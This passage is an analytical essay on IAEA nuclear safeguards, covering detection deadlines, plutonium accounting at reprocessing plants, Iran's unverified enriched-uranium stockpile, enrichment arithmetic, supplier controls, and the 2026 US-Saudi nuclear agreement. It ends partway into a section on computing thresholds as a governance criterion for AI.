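Outsiders cannot check whether the inspection targets for a particular country are strict enough, because the State-level approaches are internal IAEA documents. In 2001 anybody could compare the published goals with the conversion times and see that the goal for metal was too long. Tailored plans probably make better use of a limited number of inspectors, but governments and independent experts now have to trust the targets in them.

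### Is a month soon enough?

In his 2005 paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, Cochran considered the estimate of 7 to 10 days for converting metal reasonable. From production and shipping dates, he calculated that Los Alamos had made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He therefore found it "puzzling" that the IAEA allowed itself a month to detect that such material was missing.

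He had similar objections to the other estimates. The lower end of the range for unirradiated compounds seemed right to him, but three weeks seemed too generous. He accepted one to three months for irradiated fuel, except in a state with a reprocessing plant of pilot scale or larger. Such a state might be able to take plutonium that the plant had already separated, so he thought the shorter estimate for compounds should apply. Similarly, he argued that an enrichment plant could reduce the conversion time for uranium enriched to below 20 per cent to weeks or months.

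Cochran wanted each detection goal to equal the lower end of the IAEA's conversion time range. The goals would then be about a week for unirradiated direct-use material, a month for irradiated fuel and three months for low enriched uranium. Checks on a store of separated plutonium would increase from 12 to 52 a year. He noted that the IAEA was already inspecting less often than its goals required, because it lacked resources and member states resisted.

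His other objection was that even prompt detection would come too late. He thought a month left no time for diplomatic pressure, or even for IAEA staff to write a report to the Board and the Board to inform the United Nations Security Council. A shorter detection goal would not solve this problem. If a state needs ten days to make its components and inspectors discover the loss on the seventh day, other governments have three days to react.

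Cochran's more important recommendations were therefore that no non-nuclear-weapon state should hold an SQ of unirradiated direct-use material or operate an enrichment plant. Many governments would have to give up activities that they regard as their right under the NPT, but the proposals follow from his argument. If a state can convert a material faster than other governments can respond, more frequent inspections cannot provide useful warning.

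One reply is that safeguards are also meant to deter. A government that expects exposure within a month may be dissuaded by the risk that sanctions or an attack will come before it has more than one or two weapons. The IAEA considers this effect essentially impossible to quantify, so it is hard to say how much deterrence a one-month goal provides or how much more a one-week goal would add.

Another reply is that a state could meet the conversion times only after years of preparation, some of which might come to light before any material went missing. State-level approaches try to detect this preparation by covering the whole route to a weapon. The reply is strong only where the IAEA can find hidden activities, which it could not do in Iraq before 1991. Even where it can, Cochran's concern about metal remains, because a state that had completed its preparations unnoticed could finish the conversion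 well before the month was over.

### Accounting for material in bulk

All these deadlines assume that inspectors can recognise a loss when they look for it. Their main tool is accountancy, and for each area of a plant the IAEA has to state the material unaccounted for (MUF) over a specific period and the accuracy of that figure. The calculation is:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

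Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and has 306 kg at the end. Its MUF is 300 + 800 − 790 − 306 = 4 kg. MUF is negative when the plant measures more material than its books show. At a bulk plant it is almost never zero, because each of the four terms contains measurement errors.

Inspectors therefore have to compare the MUF with its expected error. If the errors are normally distributed with standard error σ, inspectors who accept a false alarm rate of 5 per cent will question any MUF above 1.64σ. The true loss must be at least 2.93σ for the MUF to have a 90 per cent chance of exceeding that level. Detecting a loss of 8 kg of plutonium with these probabilities requires a standard error of no more than 8 ÷ 2.93, or about 2.7 kg.

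Cochran put the inventory difference, the American term for MUF, at 0.5 to 1 per cent of throughput in reprocessing plants. Spent fuel from light-water reactors contains about 1 per cent plutonium, so the difference would be about 50 to 100 grams of plutonium per tonne of fuel reprocessed.

| Plant | Fuel processed per year | Plutonium in that fuel | 0.5 to 1 per cent of the plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
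| Pilot scale | 80 tonnes | 800 kg | 4 to 8 kg (0.5 to 1 SQ) |
| Large commercial | 800 tonnes | 8,000 kg | 40 to 80 kg (5 to 10 SQ) |

A standard error of 2.7 kg at the large plant would be 0.034 per cent of its annual throughput. To achieve that, the plant would have to measure its plutonium about 15 to 30 times more accurately than Cochran's figures suggest it does. On those figures, the uncertainty grows by roughly one SQ every month or two.

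Better instruments help less than one might expect, because random errors partly cancel over many measurements but a constant bias does not. Suppose the large plant measures its plutonium in 200 batches of 40 kg, each with a random error of 0.5 per cent, or 0.2 kg. Some measurements are too high and others too low, so the error for the year is only 0.2 × √200, or about 2.8 kg. If the instrument instead has a constant bias of 0.5 per cent, the errors add up to 40 kg, and measuring more batches does not reduce the total.

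The IAEA could also draw up balances more often. In one month the large plant processes about 670 kg of plutonium, and 0.5 to 1 per cent of that is 3 to 7 kg, which is less than one SQ. Monthly balances would make a sudden loss easier to see but would help less with a slow one, since a constant bias adds up from month to month. Each full inventory also interrupts production, and estimating the contents of the equipment while the plant is running introduces another source of error.

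Japan's reprocessing plant at Tokai, which opened in 1977, shows how these differences build up. In January 2003 Japanese officials acknowledged a cumulative shortfall of 206 kg of plutonium, about 3 per cent of the total over a quarter of a century. Within a few months they had reduced the figure to 59 kg, explaining the rest as plutonium that had gone into waste or decayed into americium. The remainder was a little under 1 per cent of the total, within Cochran's range, but it still amounted to seven SQs. Tokai was a small plant, and the one Japan has been building at Rokkasho since the 1990s is designed for 800 tonnes of fuel a year.

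The shortfall at Tokai is not evidence of diversion, but officials needed years of records to explain most of it, which is longer than any timeliness goal allows. During such an investigation, inspectors have to rely on other evidence that the material never left the plant.

That evidence comes from containment and surveillance. At a reprocessing plant, inspectors can watch the exits, check that the pipework matches the declared design and verify the operator's instruments. Cochran gives little weight to these measures in concluding that a state could take one SQ a month from a large plant with little risk of detection unless somebody informed on it. They lower the risk of undetected diversion, but by an amount that is hard to express as a probability. The sensitivity of accountancy can be quantified, and at a large reprocessing plant it falls well short of what is needed to detect the loss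 of one SQ.

### Iran's uninspected stockpile

Iran's enriched uranium poses a simpler problem, because the IAEA knew quite precisely how much there was. It estimated that on 13 June 2025, when Israel began to attack Iranian nuclear sites, Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 9,040.5 kg as uranium hexafluoride. The IAEA reports each part of the stock as enriched "up to" a certain level, so the last two columns of the table are upper limits.

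| Enrichment, up to | Uranium in hexafluoride | Uranium-235 at most | SQs at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |
| 20 per cent | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 1.5 |
| 5 per cent | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| 2 per cent | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |

The 1.5 SQs in the second row apply if the material is enriched to exactly 20 per cent and so counts as highly enriched. Just below that level, it would be about half an SQ.

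The most enriched part of the stock contains 440.9 × 0.60 = 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 SQs of 25 kg each. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Associated Press that the stockpile could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs if it decided to, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. He added that this did not mean Iran had such a weapon. His figure is close to the number of SQs, although the two measure different things.

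Highly enriched uranium hexafluoride is a pure compound, so the IAEA's estimated conversion time is one to three weeks and its timeliness goal is one month. Before the attacks, inspectors were well within that goal because they inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA wrote its letter about the overdue verification nearly seven weeks after the first attack.

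In Cairo in September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections. Inspectors returned to several undamaged sites, but not to those that had held most of the enriched uranium. In November the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the material at the damaged sites. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record of seals, camera images and visits that lets inspectors rely on an earlier measurement. Once the record is broken, they have to find the material and measure it again.

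The IAEA has a figure for the opening stock but no reliable data on what has happened since, and it cannot calculate material unaccounted for (MUF) without a closing stock. Iran is obliged to report on the state of the material and the damaged sites, and the IAEA would then have to verify that report. Some of the uranium may be buried or lost, which would leave a difference that even full cooperation might not explain.

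Iran declared the Cairo agreement void on 20 November 2025, and renewed American and Israeli attacks from 28 February 2026 stopped inspections again. On 13 November 2026, seventeen months after the first attacks, Grossi reported that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge "more than a year" earlier. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* also quotes his finding that the IAEA could not conclude that no material had been diverted. Inspectors could not locate the 440.9 kg or the 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium.

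The introduction to the Iranian news site Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the same report, stresses that the finding does not prove any diversion to weapons. That is correct, and the objective of safeguards does not require such proof. The IAEA has some indirect evidence about where the uranium is. In February 2026 it saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium hexafluoride enriched to 20 and 60 per cent, but such images cannot show how much uranium is inside. In June, Grossi spoke of a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still near there, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

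The two sides disagree about why inspectors are still kept out. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that past attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards legally unenforceable and practically impossible, and repeated in November that the necessary conditions did not exist. Britain and its partners replied to this kind of argument that September in a joint statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), which cited the IAEA's position that no technical or nuclear safety reason prevented access to the damaged sites at the time. Iran's fear of further attacks is understandable, since its nuclear sites have been bombed in two successive years. But its safeguards agreement does not allow it to suspend inspections, and the IAEA has offered to discuss changes to its methods that would address Iran's security concerns.

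The case supports Cochran's doubts about diplomacy. European governments triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect in September 2025, more than three months after inspectors lost access. The IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council only in September 2026, its first referral of Iran in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Both steps took much longer than the one to three weeks the IAEA allows for converting this material, and neither restored access. Still, Iran is an unusual test of the system, because inspectors left during a war and everyone knew from the first day that they could no longer see the uranium.

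The parties came closest to a solution with a memorandum that the American and Iranian presidents signed on 17 June 2026. A final agreement would have dealt with the enriched uranium partly by diluting it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Diluting the 60 per cent material to below 20 per cent would have made it indirect-use material, with a conversion time of months instead of weeks. On 8 July President Trump declared the memorandum over.

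## Why enrichment and reprocessing are the sensitive stages

Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium has a one-month detection deadline, while its 5 per cent enriched uranium has a one-year deadline, although both came from the same enrichment programme. Enrichment past 20 per cent turns uranium into unirradiated direct-use material, and reprocessing does the same to the plutonium in spent fuel. No other stage of the fuel cycle creates such material. The table shows how uranium and plutonium change through the cycle, using the categories and conversion times in the IAEA glossary.

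| Stage | Material going in | Material coming out | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and milling | Ore, which has no category | Yellowcake (indirect-use) | 3 to 12 months once it is yellowcake |
| Conversion | Yellowcake (indirect-use) | Natural uranium hexafluoride (indirect-use) | Stays at 3 to 12 months |
| Enrichment to below 20 per cent | Natural uranium (indirect-use) | Low enriched uranium (indirect-use) | Stays at 3 to 12 months |
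| Enrichment to 20 per cent or more | Natural or low enriched uranium (indirect-use) | Highly enriched uranium (unirradiated direct-use) | Falls from 3–12 months to 1–3 weeks |
| Fabrication of ordinary fuel | Low enriched uranium (indirect-use) | Fresh fuel (indirect-use) | Stays at 3 to 12 months |
| Fabrication of MOX fuel | Separated plutonium (unirradiated direct-use) | Fresh MOX (unirradiated direct-use) | Stays at 1 to 3 weeks |
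| Reactor running on natural or low enriched uranium | Fresh fuel (indirect-use) | Spent fuel containing plutonium (irradiated direct-use) | Falls from 3–12 months to 1–3 months |
| Reactor running on highly enriched uranium or MOX | Fresh fuel (unirradiated direct-use) | Spent fuel (irradiated direct-use) | Rises from 1–3 weeks to 1–3 months |
| Storage of spent fuel | Spent fuel (irradiated direct-use) | The same | Stays at 1 to 3 months |
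| Reprocessing | Spent fuel (irradiated direct-use) | Separated plutonium (unirradiated direct-use) and recovered uranium | Falls from 1–3 months to 1–3 weeks |

An ordinary power reactor also produces direct-use material, because it turns some of its uranium into plutonium. But that plutonium stays in highly radioactive fuel assemblies, which can be counted, until somebody reprocesses them. Inspectors at reactors therefore spend most of their effort confirming that every assembly is in its recorded location. They also have to check that the operator is not irradiating undeclared uranium, which the IAEA classes as misuse of the plant.

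The table understates how much an enrichment or reprocessing plant shortens the time a state would need to make a weapon, because the IAEA's conversion times assume that the state already has the plant. Building a first reprocessing plant shortens that time but changes no figure in the table.

### Separative work

The two enrichment rows in the table differ only in how far the operator goes. Separative work measures the effort involved. An enrichment plant divides a quantity of feed (F) into product (P) and tails (T), and the standard formula is:

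separative work = P × V(product) + T × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

V is a function of the enrichment x of each stream, written as a fraction:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as uranium approaches either pure isotope. A plant therefore does separative work both by enriching the product and by depleting the tails. Separative work measures how much separation a plant achieves and is expressed in kilograms, called separative work units (SWU). The electricity needed per SWU varies greatly with the method.

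Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium at 90 per cent from natural uranium, which contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and leaves 0.25 per cent in the tails. It needs 194.7 kg of feed and leaves 193.7 kg of tails. The separative work is

1 × 1.758 + 193.7 × 5.959 − 194.7 × 4.869 ≈ 208 SWU

If the plant stopped at a lower enrichment and resumed later with the same tails, the total work would be the same, so the formula gives the share already done at any intermediate enrichment.

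| Enrichment reached | Uranium left to process (kg) | Uranium-238 per part of uranium-235 | Share of separative work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711 per cent (natural) | 194.7 | 140 | 0 |
| 5 per cent | 18.9 | 19 | 72 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 4.5 | 4 | 91 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 1.5 | 0.7 | 98 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 1.0 | 0.1 | 100 per cent |

Most of the separative work comes early because natural uranium contains so much uranium-238. By 5 per cent enrichment, the plant has already removed about six-sevenths of the uranium-238 that accompanied each part of uranium-235, and has only a tenth of the original mass left to process. The shares depend little on the choice of tails. With tails of 0.3 per cent, each falls by less than one percentage point.

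In The Pulse of NH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*, Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, describes enrichment to 20 per cent as "the majority of work" needed for weapon-grade uranium. This understates the share, which is about nine-tenths by the separative work formula. The IAEA's 20 per cent threshold therefore comes near the end of the effort, yet the agency still treats uranium just below it as months away from a weapon.

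Selling 5 per cent fuel is much less dangerous than selling weapon-grade uranium, because a buyer without an enrichment plant cannot do the remaining 28 per cent of the work. For a buyer that has a plant, the same fuel is a large head start. Suppliers therefore sell reactor fuel fairly freely and are much more careful with the means of making it.

### One plant, two products

An enrichment plant separates the same two isotopes at every enrichment level, so the equipment that makes reactor fuel can also help make weapon material. A large power reactor takes in roughly 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, and enriching that much uranium to 4.5 per cent requires about 137,000 SWU. One SQ of highly enriched uranium, at 90 per cent, requires about 5,800 SWU. A plant just big enough to keep one reactor running therefore has the capacity to produce about 24 SQs a year, and a state would need only a small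 fraction of that capacity for its first weapon.

*Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (Grape, Branger and colleagues, 2025) examines why ten states chose uranium or plutonium for their early weapons programmes. South Africa's history shows how the purpose of enrichment can change. The country had large uranium reserves and decided in the early 1970s to sell ore concentrate. Enriched uranium would fetch more, so it developed its own enrichment process. As its capacity grew, the purpose shifted to producing weapon material. The government had approved a programme on peaceful nuclear explosions in 1971, and IAEA safeguards officials estimate that the programme turned military around 1974.

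A reprocessing plant's normal product, separated plutonium, is unirradiated direct-use material whether it is meant for reactor fuel or a weapon. An enrichment plant that keeps to 5 per cent produces only indirect-use material, and its operator would have to change how the plant runs to produce direct-use material. Governments can therefore limit the enrichment level of what the plant makes, as the 20 per cent rule does. There is no equivalent limit for plutonium, because its isotopic composition makes almost no difference to its category.

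This difference also affects how easily inspectors can detect violations. The International Panel on Fissile Materials thought a ban on producing material for weapons would be relatively easy to verify at an enrichment plant that had never made highly enriched uranium, because a single particle of it in dust wiped from a surface would reveal illicit production. Verification is harder at plants contaminated by past production, although isotopic signatures or the age of the particles might distinguish old material from new. Reprocessing plants separate plutonium in normal operation, so finding it there is not evidence of a violation, and inspectors have to show that none is missing. Measurement errors make this difficult at large plants.

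Inspectors can apply either method only to a plant they know about. Grape and colleagues judge enrichment plants easier to hide than reactors, because they can be compact and release little that others could detect. Satellites can spot a reactor's building, cooling towers or warm water discharge. Purchases of vacuum components and corrosion-resistant materials are often better clues to an enrichment plant.

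It also makes sense to concentrate controls on fissile material because producing it is the hardest part of making a weapon. Building and running enrichment plants took about half the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, and plutonium production brought the share to about 80 per cent. Modern centrifuges have made enrichment far cheaper, but a government with a working plant has still overcome much of the difficulty, even if it has done no weapons work.

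### The division of 1946

The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed solving the same problem by taking the dangerous stages away from governments. Its consultants considered an activity dangerous if it solved, directly or after minor changes, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough uranium-235 or plutonium of suitable quality, and turning it into a weapon. Mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on explosives met that test, but radioactive tracers for medicine and research, small research reactors and power reactors running on denatured fuel did not.

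The consultants did not believe that inspections could make national control of the dangerous activities safe. A government could build an enrichment plant to make fuel and later decide to make weapons, so inspectors would have to judge its motives. If only an international agency could lawfully run such plants, any plant in national hands would be a violation whatever its purpose, and inspectors would only have to find it. The agency would also spread its plants among countries so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory.

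Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected it. The system that governments eventually built allows any state to own enrichment and reprocessing plants if it accepts inspection. Because a declared enrichment plant is lawful under this system, inspectors must again check how its owner uses it, and the advantage the consultants valued most is lost.

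Some activities on the 1946 list have also dropped out of the controls. The consultants put mining first because control of the ore would expose every hidden plant that needed it, but INFCIRC/153 excludes mining and ore processing. Nations may also own reactors that make plutonium. Enrichment and reprocessing are still restricted, but mostly by the countries that sell the technology.

### Supplier restraint

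India's 1974 test of a nuclear explosive, which used plutonium from a research reactor supplied by Canada, led the main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group now has 48 member states, which agree on guidelines for nuclear exports that the IAEA publishes as INFCIRC/254. One part of the guidelines covers items made specifically for nuclear use, and the other covers dual-use goods, which also have industrial uses.

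The guidelines ask suppliers to exercise restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants and technology, in addition to requiring the usual IAEA safeguards. A country that buys an enrichment plant should also agree not to use it, or any plant based on its technology, to produce uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent. This condition applies the line from Hafstad's 1954 memorandum to equipment. It restricts the plant's production far more than its capability, as the separative work figures show.

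In 2011 the group added more specific conditions. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), suppliers should authorise such exports only if the buyer has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force or, "pending this", is implementing appropriate safeguards agreements with the IAEA. These may include a regional accounting arrangement approved by the Agency's Board. The exception accommodates Argentina and Brazil, which jointly account for and inspect each other's nuclear material but have not adopted the protocol.

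The guidelines are not legally binding, so each government decides what restraint means in a particular sale. They also do nothing about a country that develops the technology itself or obtains it from outside the group. South Africa developed its own process, and Pakistan's programme used enrichment technology that Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Grape and colleagues studied ten weapons programmes and concluded that the effect of export controls and safeguards depended heavily on international relations and the circumstances of each case. Relations with other governments and with smuggling networks seemed to matter much more to a state's choice of route than uranium resources, which affected only one case.

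### Agreements that bar both stages

A supplier can go beyond restraint and ask a customer to give up both technologies. The United States does this through its civil nuclear cooperation agreements, known as 123 agreements after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The National Law Review's *United States Opens a New Chapter in Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) reports 50 partner countries, plus Taiwan and the IAEA. Every agreement must require, among other conditions, IAEA safeguards on the material supplied and American consent before the partner enriches or reprocesses it.

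These conditions apply only to what the United States supplies, so a partner could still build a plant and run it on uranium from elsewhere. The United Arab Emirates ruled this out in 2009 by renouncing enrichment and reprocessing altogether, a commitment specialists call the "gold standard". Congress has generally supported it, but the United States has not insisted on it with every partner, since countries with their own nuclear industries are unlikely to accept it.

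The United Arab Emirates bought its reactors from South Korea and its fuel abroad, which shows that a state can run a substantial nuclear power programme without an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Such a state has to trust foreign suppliers to keep delivering. A government that fears a political embargo has a reasonable argument for enriching its own uranium, even if doing so costs more than importing fuel.

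The IAEA's fuel bank addresses the fear of losing access to reactor fuel. The Board of Governors approved the bank in December 2010. The Agency opened the store in 2017 at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, eastern Kazakhstan, and it received its uranium in 2019. The bank holds up to 90 tonnes of low enriched uranium, enough for roughly one core of a large light-water reactor. A state can buy from it if exceptional circumstances cut off its normal supply and the market cannot replace it. The state must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the IAEA must have found no diversion of its declared material. Russia keeps a similar reserve at Angarsk, and the United States has one made from surplus weapons uranium.

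States can use the fuel bank without renouncing enrichment. Requiring them to renounce it would have made agreement in the Board much harder, because many developing countries saw fuel guarantees as an attempt to take away their rights. However, without that requirement, the bank does less to prevent proliferation. It addresses concerns about security of supply, but it cannot dissuade a government that wants an enrichment plant for prestige, for export income or to keep open the option of building a weapon.

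Supplying a country with fuel does not remove the reason for reprocessing either, because plutonium forms in the fuel after it arrives. The supplier also has to take back the spent fuel, as Russia agreed to do with the fuel it delivers to Iran's power reactor at Bushehr. Most suppliers are unwilling to accept foreign spent fuel, partly because of opposition at home, so it usually stays in the customer's country.

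### The US-Saudi agreement

The United States is departing from the gold standard in the Gulf itself. U.S. Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Saudi Energy Minister Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman signed a 30-year cooperation agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) calls it the legal foundation for a multi-billion-dollar partnership. President Trump submitted the agreement to Congress on 24 August.

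Saudi Arabia plans two large power reactors and in 2023 announced that it wanted the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including enrichment for its own use and for export. Its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States does not require it to give up enrichment or reprocessing. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) describes a two-year study of whether enrichment in the kingdom would be commercially viable. If the study finds that it would be, one option is a plant that the United States builds and operates, so that Saudi Arabia does not gain access to the technology. If not, Saudi Arabia will reportedly be free after ten years to enrich uranium on its own or with another partner. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology under such an agreement.

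According to the Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), a critical commentary from a libertarian think tank, any enrichment under the US-Saudi agreement would start below 5 per cent and could reach 20 per cent after further review. Trump's claim that the agreement does not allow enrichment is true only in the sense that nobody may start without a further American decision. Two side letters on how the parties will carry out the agreement remain classified.

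Saudi Arabia would accept a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would apply after its Board approved it, but would not have to adopt the additional protocol. PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn* reported that an American document on the plan listed enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing as the most sensitive areas of cooperation. Inspectors could visit the covered sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if already there. Grossi has called the inspection provisions satisfactory.

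However, these powers apply only where cooperation with the United States takes place. The additional protocol is mainly meant to help inspectors find undeclared plants, and enrichment plants are the easiest to hide. Short-notice visits to a declared plant would help detect misuse there, but they would do little to find a second plant built with skills learned at the first. The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the suppliers' 2011 condition. The United States could argue that a safeguards agreement approved by the Board meets the exception, but the words "pending this" imply that the protocol will follow, and Saudi Arabia has refused it.

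An American-operated plant would partly revive the 1946 idea, but a single foreign government would own it instead of an international agency. Secrecy about the machines would make it harder for Saudi engineers to copy them, but would not stop the Saudi government from seizing the plant. Davenport also questions how Washington would secure the plant in a war. The concern is real because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that his country would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran developed a bomb.

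Secretary of State Marco Rubio defends the agreement by arguing that Saudi Arabia could otherwise have turned to China or Russia. This is a serious argument, since one supplier's refusal protects against proliferation only if the others refuse too. The suppliers' guidelines were meant to prevent that kind of competition. If the most influential supplier treats its own conditions as negotiable, it will have a harder time holding the others to them. The Emirates could also ask to reopen their 2009 agreement, which entitles them to terms no less favourable than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East.

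Zengerle (2026), in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, reported on 1 December that senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey expected a vote within days on their resolution to block the US-Saudi civilian nuclear agreement. According to The Times of Israel's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns*, the agreement can take effect after 14 December unless both houses vote against it, and Trump could veto their resolution. The Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, in *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), expected the agreement to enter into force that month, although the Democratic majorities elected in November could make it hard to carry out. Trump also insists that Saudi Arabia first recognise Israel, which the text does not require.

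### The treaty right to peaceful technology

Article IV of the NPT recognises the inalienable right of all parties to "develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination". The right is subject to the treaty's ban on weapons. Many governments read the right as covering enrichment and reprocessing. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States has long argued that it does not.

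The article mentions neither technology, so its wording cannot settle the matter, but practice favours the broader reading. Japan has both kinds of plant under IAEA safeguards, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil enrich uranium, and other parties do not treat these countries as violators. Even the Arms Control Association, which opposes the Saudi agreement, accepts that the kingdom may lawfully enrich uranium under safeguards.

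But a right to develop a technology does not include a right to buy it from a particular seller. Article IV also commits the parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information, but states can disagree about what is possible, and the treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons. Restraint by suppliers is therefore easier to defend in law than a general ban. A voluntary renunciation, like the Emirates', is easier still to defend because the state accepts it in return for something it wants.

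The complaint about discrimination is stronger politically than legally. The countries that ask others to forgo enrichment mostly have enrichment plants of their own or buy from close allies that do. Cochran's proposal to end enrichment in all non-nuclear-weapon states would at least apply the same rule to Japan and Saudi Arabia, but it would let the nuclear-weapon states keep their plants. The 1946 plan was fairer in this respect because the United States would also have handed over its plants.

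### Reactors that need no enriched fuel

Some reactors run on natural uranium, usually with heavy water to slow the neutrons. A state with such a reactor can obtain plutonium without enriching uranium, so controls on enrichment alone would miss this route. According to Grape and colleagues, India obtained the CIRUS heavy-water research reactor from Canada in 1954 and began designing a reprocessing plant, Phoenix, while CIRUS was still under construction. The reactor and plant gave India its first weapon-grade plutonium in 1964. India described the plutonium as peaceful to comply with Canadian requirements, and also described its 1974 nuclear explosion as peaceful.

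Sweden's early programme had a similar plan, using Swedish uranium and heavy water from Norway. Sweden considered enrichment too demanding and expensive, and acquired land for a reprocessing plant before it gave up its weapons plans and signed the NPT in 1968. Both states could avoid enrichment by using natural-uranium reactors, but this made reprocessing more important.

Heavy-water reactors are also harder to safeguard. Many refuel while running, so assemblies move in and out throughout the year and inspectors cannot rely on checking a closed core. The low burn-up of their fuel also leaves its plutonium closer to weapon-grade. According to Grape and colleagues, exporters often preferred to supply these reactors as finished plants to discourage customers from developing enrichment and reprocessing. That reasoning held better for enrichment than for reprocessing.

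Heavy water and pure graphite can both slow neutrons in a reactor fuelled with natural uranium, which can allow a state to make plutonium without an enrichment plant. States with an additional protocol must therefore report exports of either substance, although neither is nuclear material. The reporting threshold is 30 tonnes of graphite to one country in twelve months. For heavy water, it is 200 kg of the deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, it contains.

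### Direct-use material without either plant

A state may also hold unirradiated direct-use material that another country produced. Highly enriched fuel for research reactors is the oldest example. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated in 2008 that civilian reactors at more than a hundred locations used such fuel, and that non-nuclear-weapon states held about ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium, mostly in research reactor fuel. Even at the minimum enrichment of 20 per cent, ten tonnes would contain two tonnes of uranium-235, or 80 SQs. These stocks have since shrunk as reactors converted to low enriched fuel and states returned material to the United States and Russia.

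MOX fuel raises the same problem with plutonium. Switzerland, for example, has no reprocessing plant but has run power reactors on MOX made from plutonium that other countries separated. A MOX assembly with half a tonne of heavy metal, 7 per cent of it plutonium, holds 35 kg of plutonium, or more than four SQs, whereas it takes three or four ordinary fresh assemblies to make up one SQ. A reactor store with a few dozen MOX assemblies can therefore hold more than a hundred SQs in a country with no enrichment or reprocessing plant.

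Enrichment and reprocessing produce direct-use material, but a state can also acquire it by buying fresh MOX or highly enriched fuel. The IAEA's material categories cover this case better than controls on plants do, because inspectors apply the same one-month detection goal to the fuel whether the state made it or bought it. Both kinds of fuel also come as countable items, which makes frequent checks practical. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* notes that some reactors can use highly enriched uranium or plutonium as fuel, which gives a government a civil reason for having them.

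Naval reactors are a harder case, because a state can withdraw their fuel from safeguards by arrangement with the IAEA. Normal safeguards stop only while the material is in naval use, and by 2008 no non-nuclear-weapon state had withdrawn any for that use. All known naval reactors need enriched uranium, historically at 50 to 97 per cent, although some designs can use much lower enrichment. A state that wants its own nuclear submarines therefore has a reason to build an enrichment plant, and Grape and colleagues cite India as an example. Under the AUKUS pact with the United States and Britain, Australia would receive submarine reactors containing highly enriched uranium, although it has neither an enrichment nor a reprocessing plant.

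## Computing power as a physical criterion for AI

The IAEA can plan its inspections around a few kilograms of uranium or plutonium because these materials have an unusual combination of properties. Several groups of researchers think computing power could serve as a similar criterion for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Lawmakers in the European Union and California already use amounts of computation to decide which AI developers have extra duties. The nuclear case suggests five tests for such a criterion.

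| Test | How nuclear material meets it |
|---|---|
| The input is necessary | No nuclear explosive works without direct-use material |
| A known amount is enough | With one SQ, the IAEA cannot exclude that a prepared state could make a device |
| Nature fixes the amount | The critical mass of a given metal is the same in every country and every decade |
| Inspectors can measure it | They can weigh material and identify its isotopes |
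| Few plants produce it | Only enrichment and reprocessing plants produce unirradiated direct-use material |

Nuclear material does not pass all five tests perfectly, because policy and cost influenced the official figures and the material in large bulk plants is difficult to measure. But the people who chose those figures set thresholds on a scale fixed by physics.

### Counting computation

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to an input. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers process a huge amount of data and adjust the weights step by step. Engineers measure the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Specialised processors called AI chips perform most of the arithmetic, and developers link thousands of them in a data centre for a large training run.

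FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP per second measures how fast a chip can do it. Policy papers often use the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, as the unit of speed. One H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second (9.89 × 10¹⁴) on numbers stored in 16 bits. The time a group of chips needs for a training run is:

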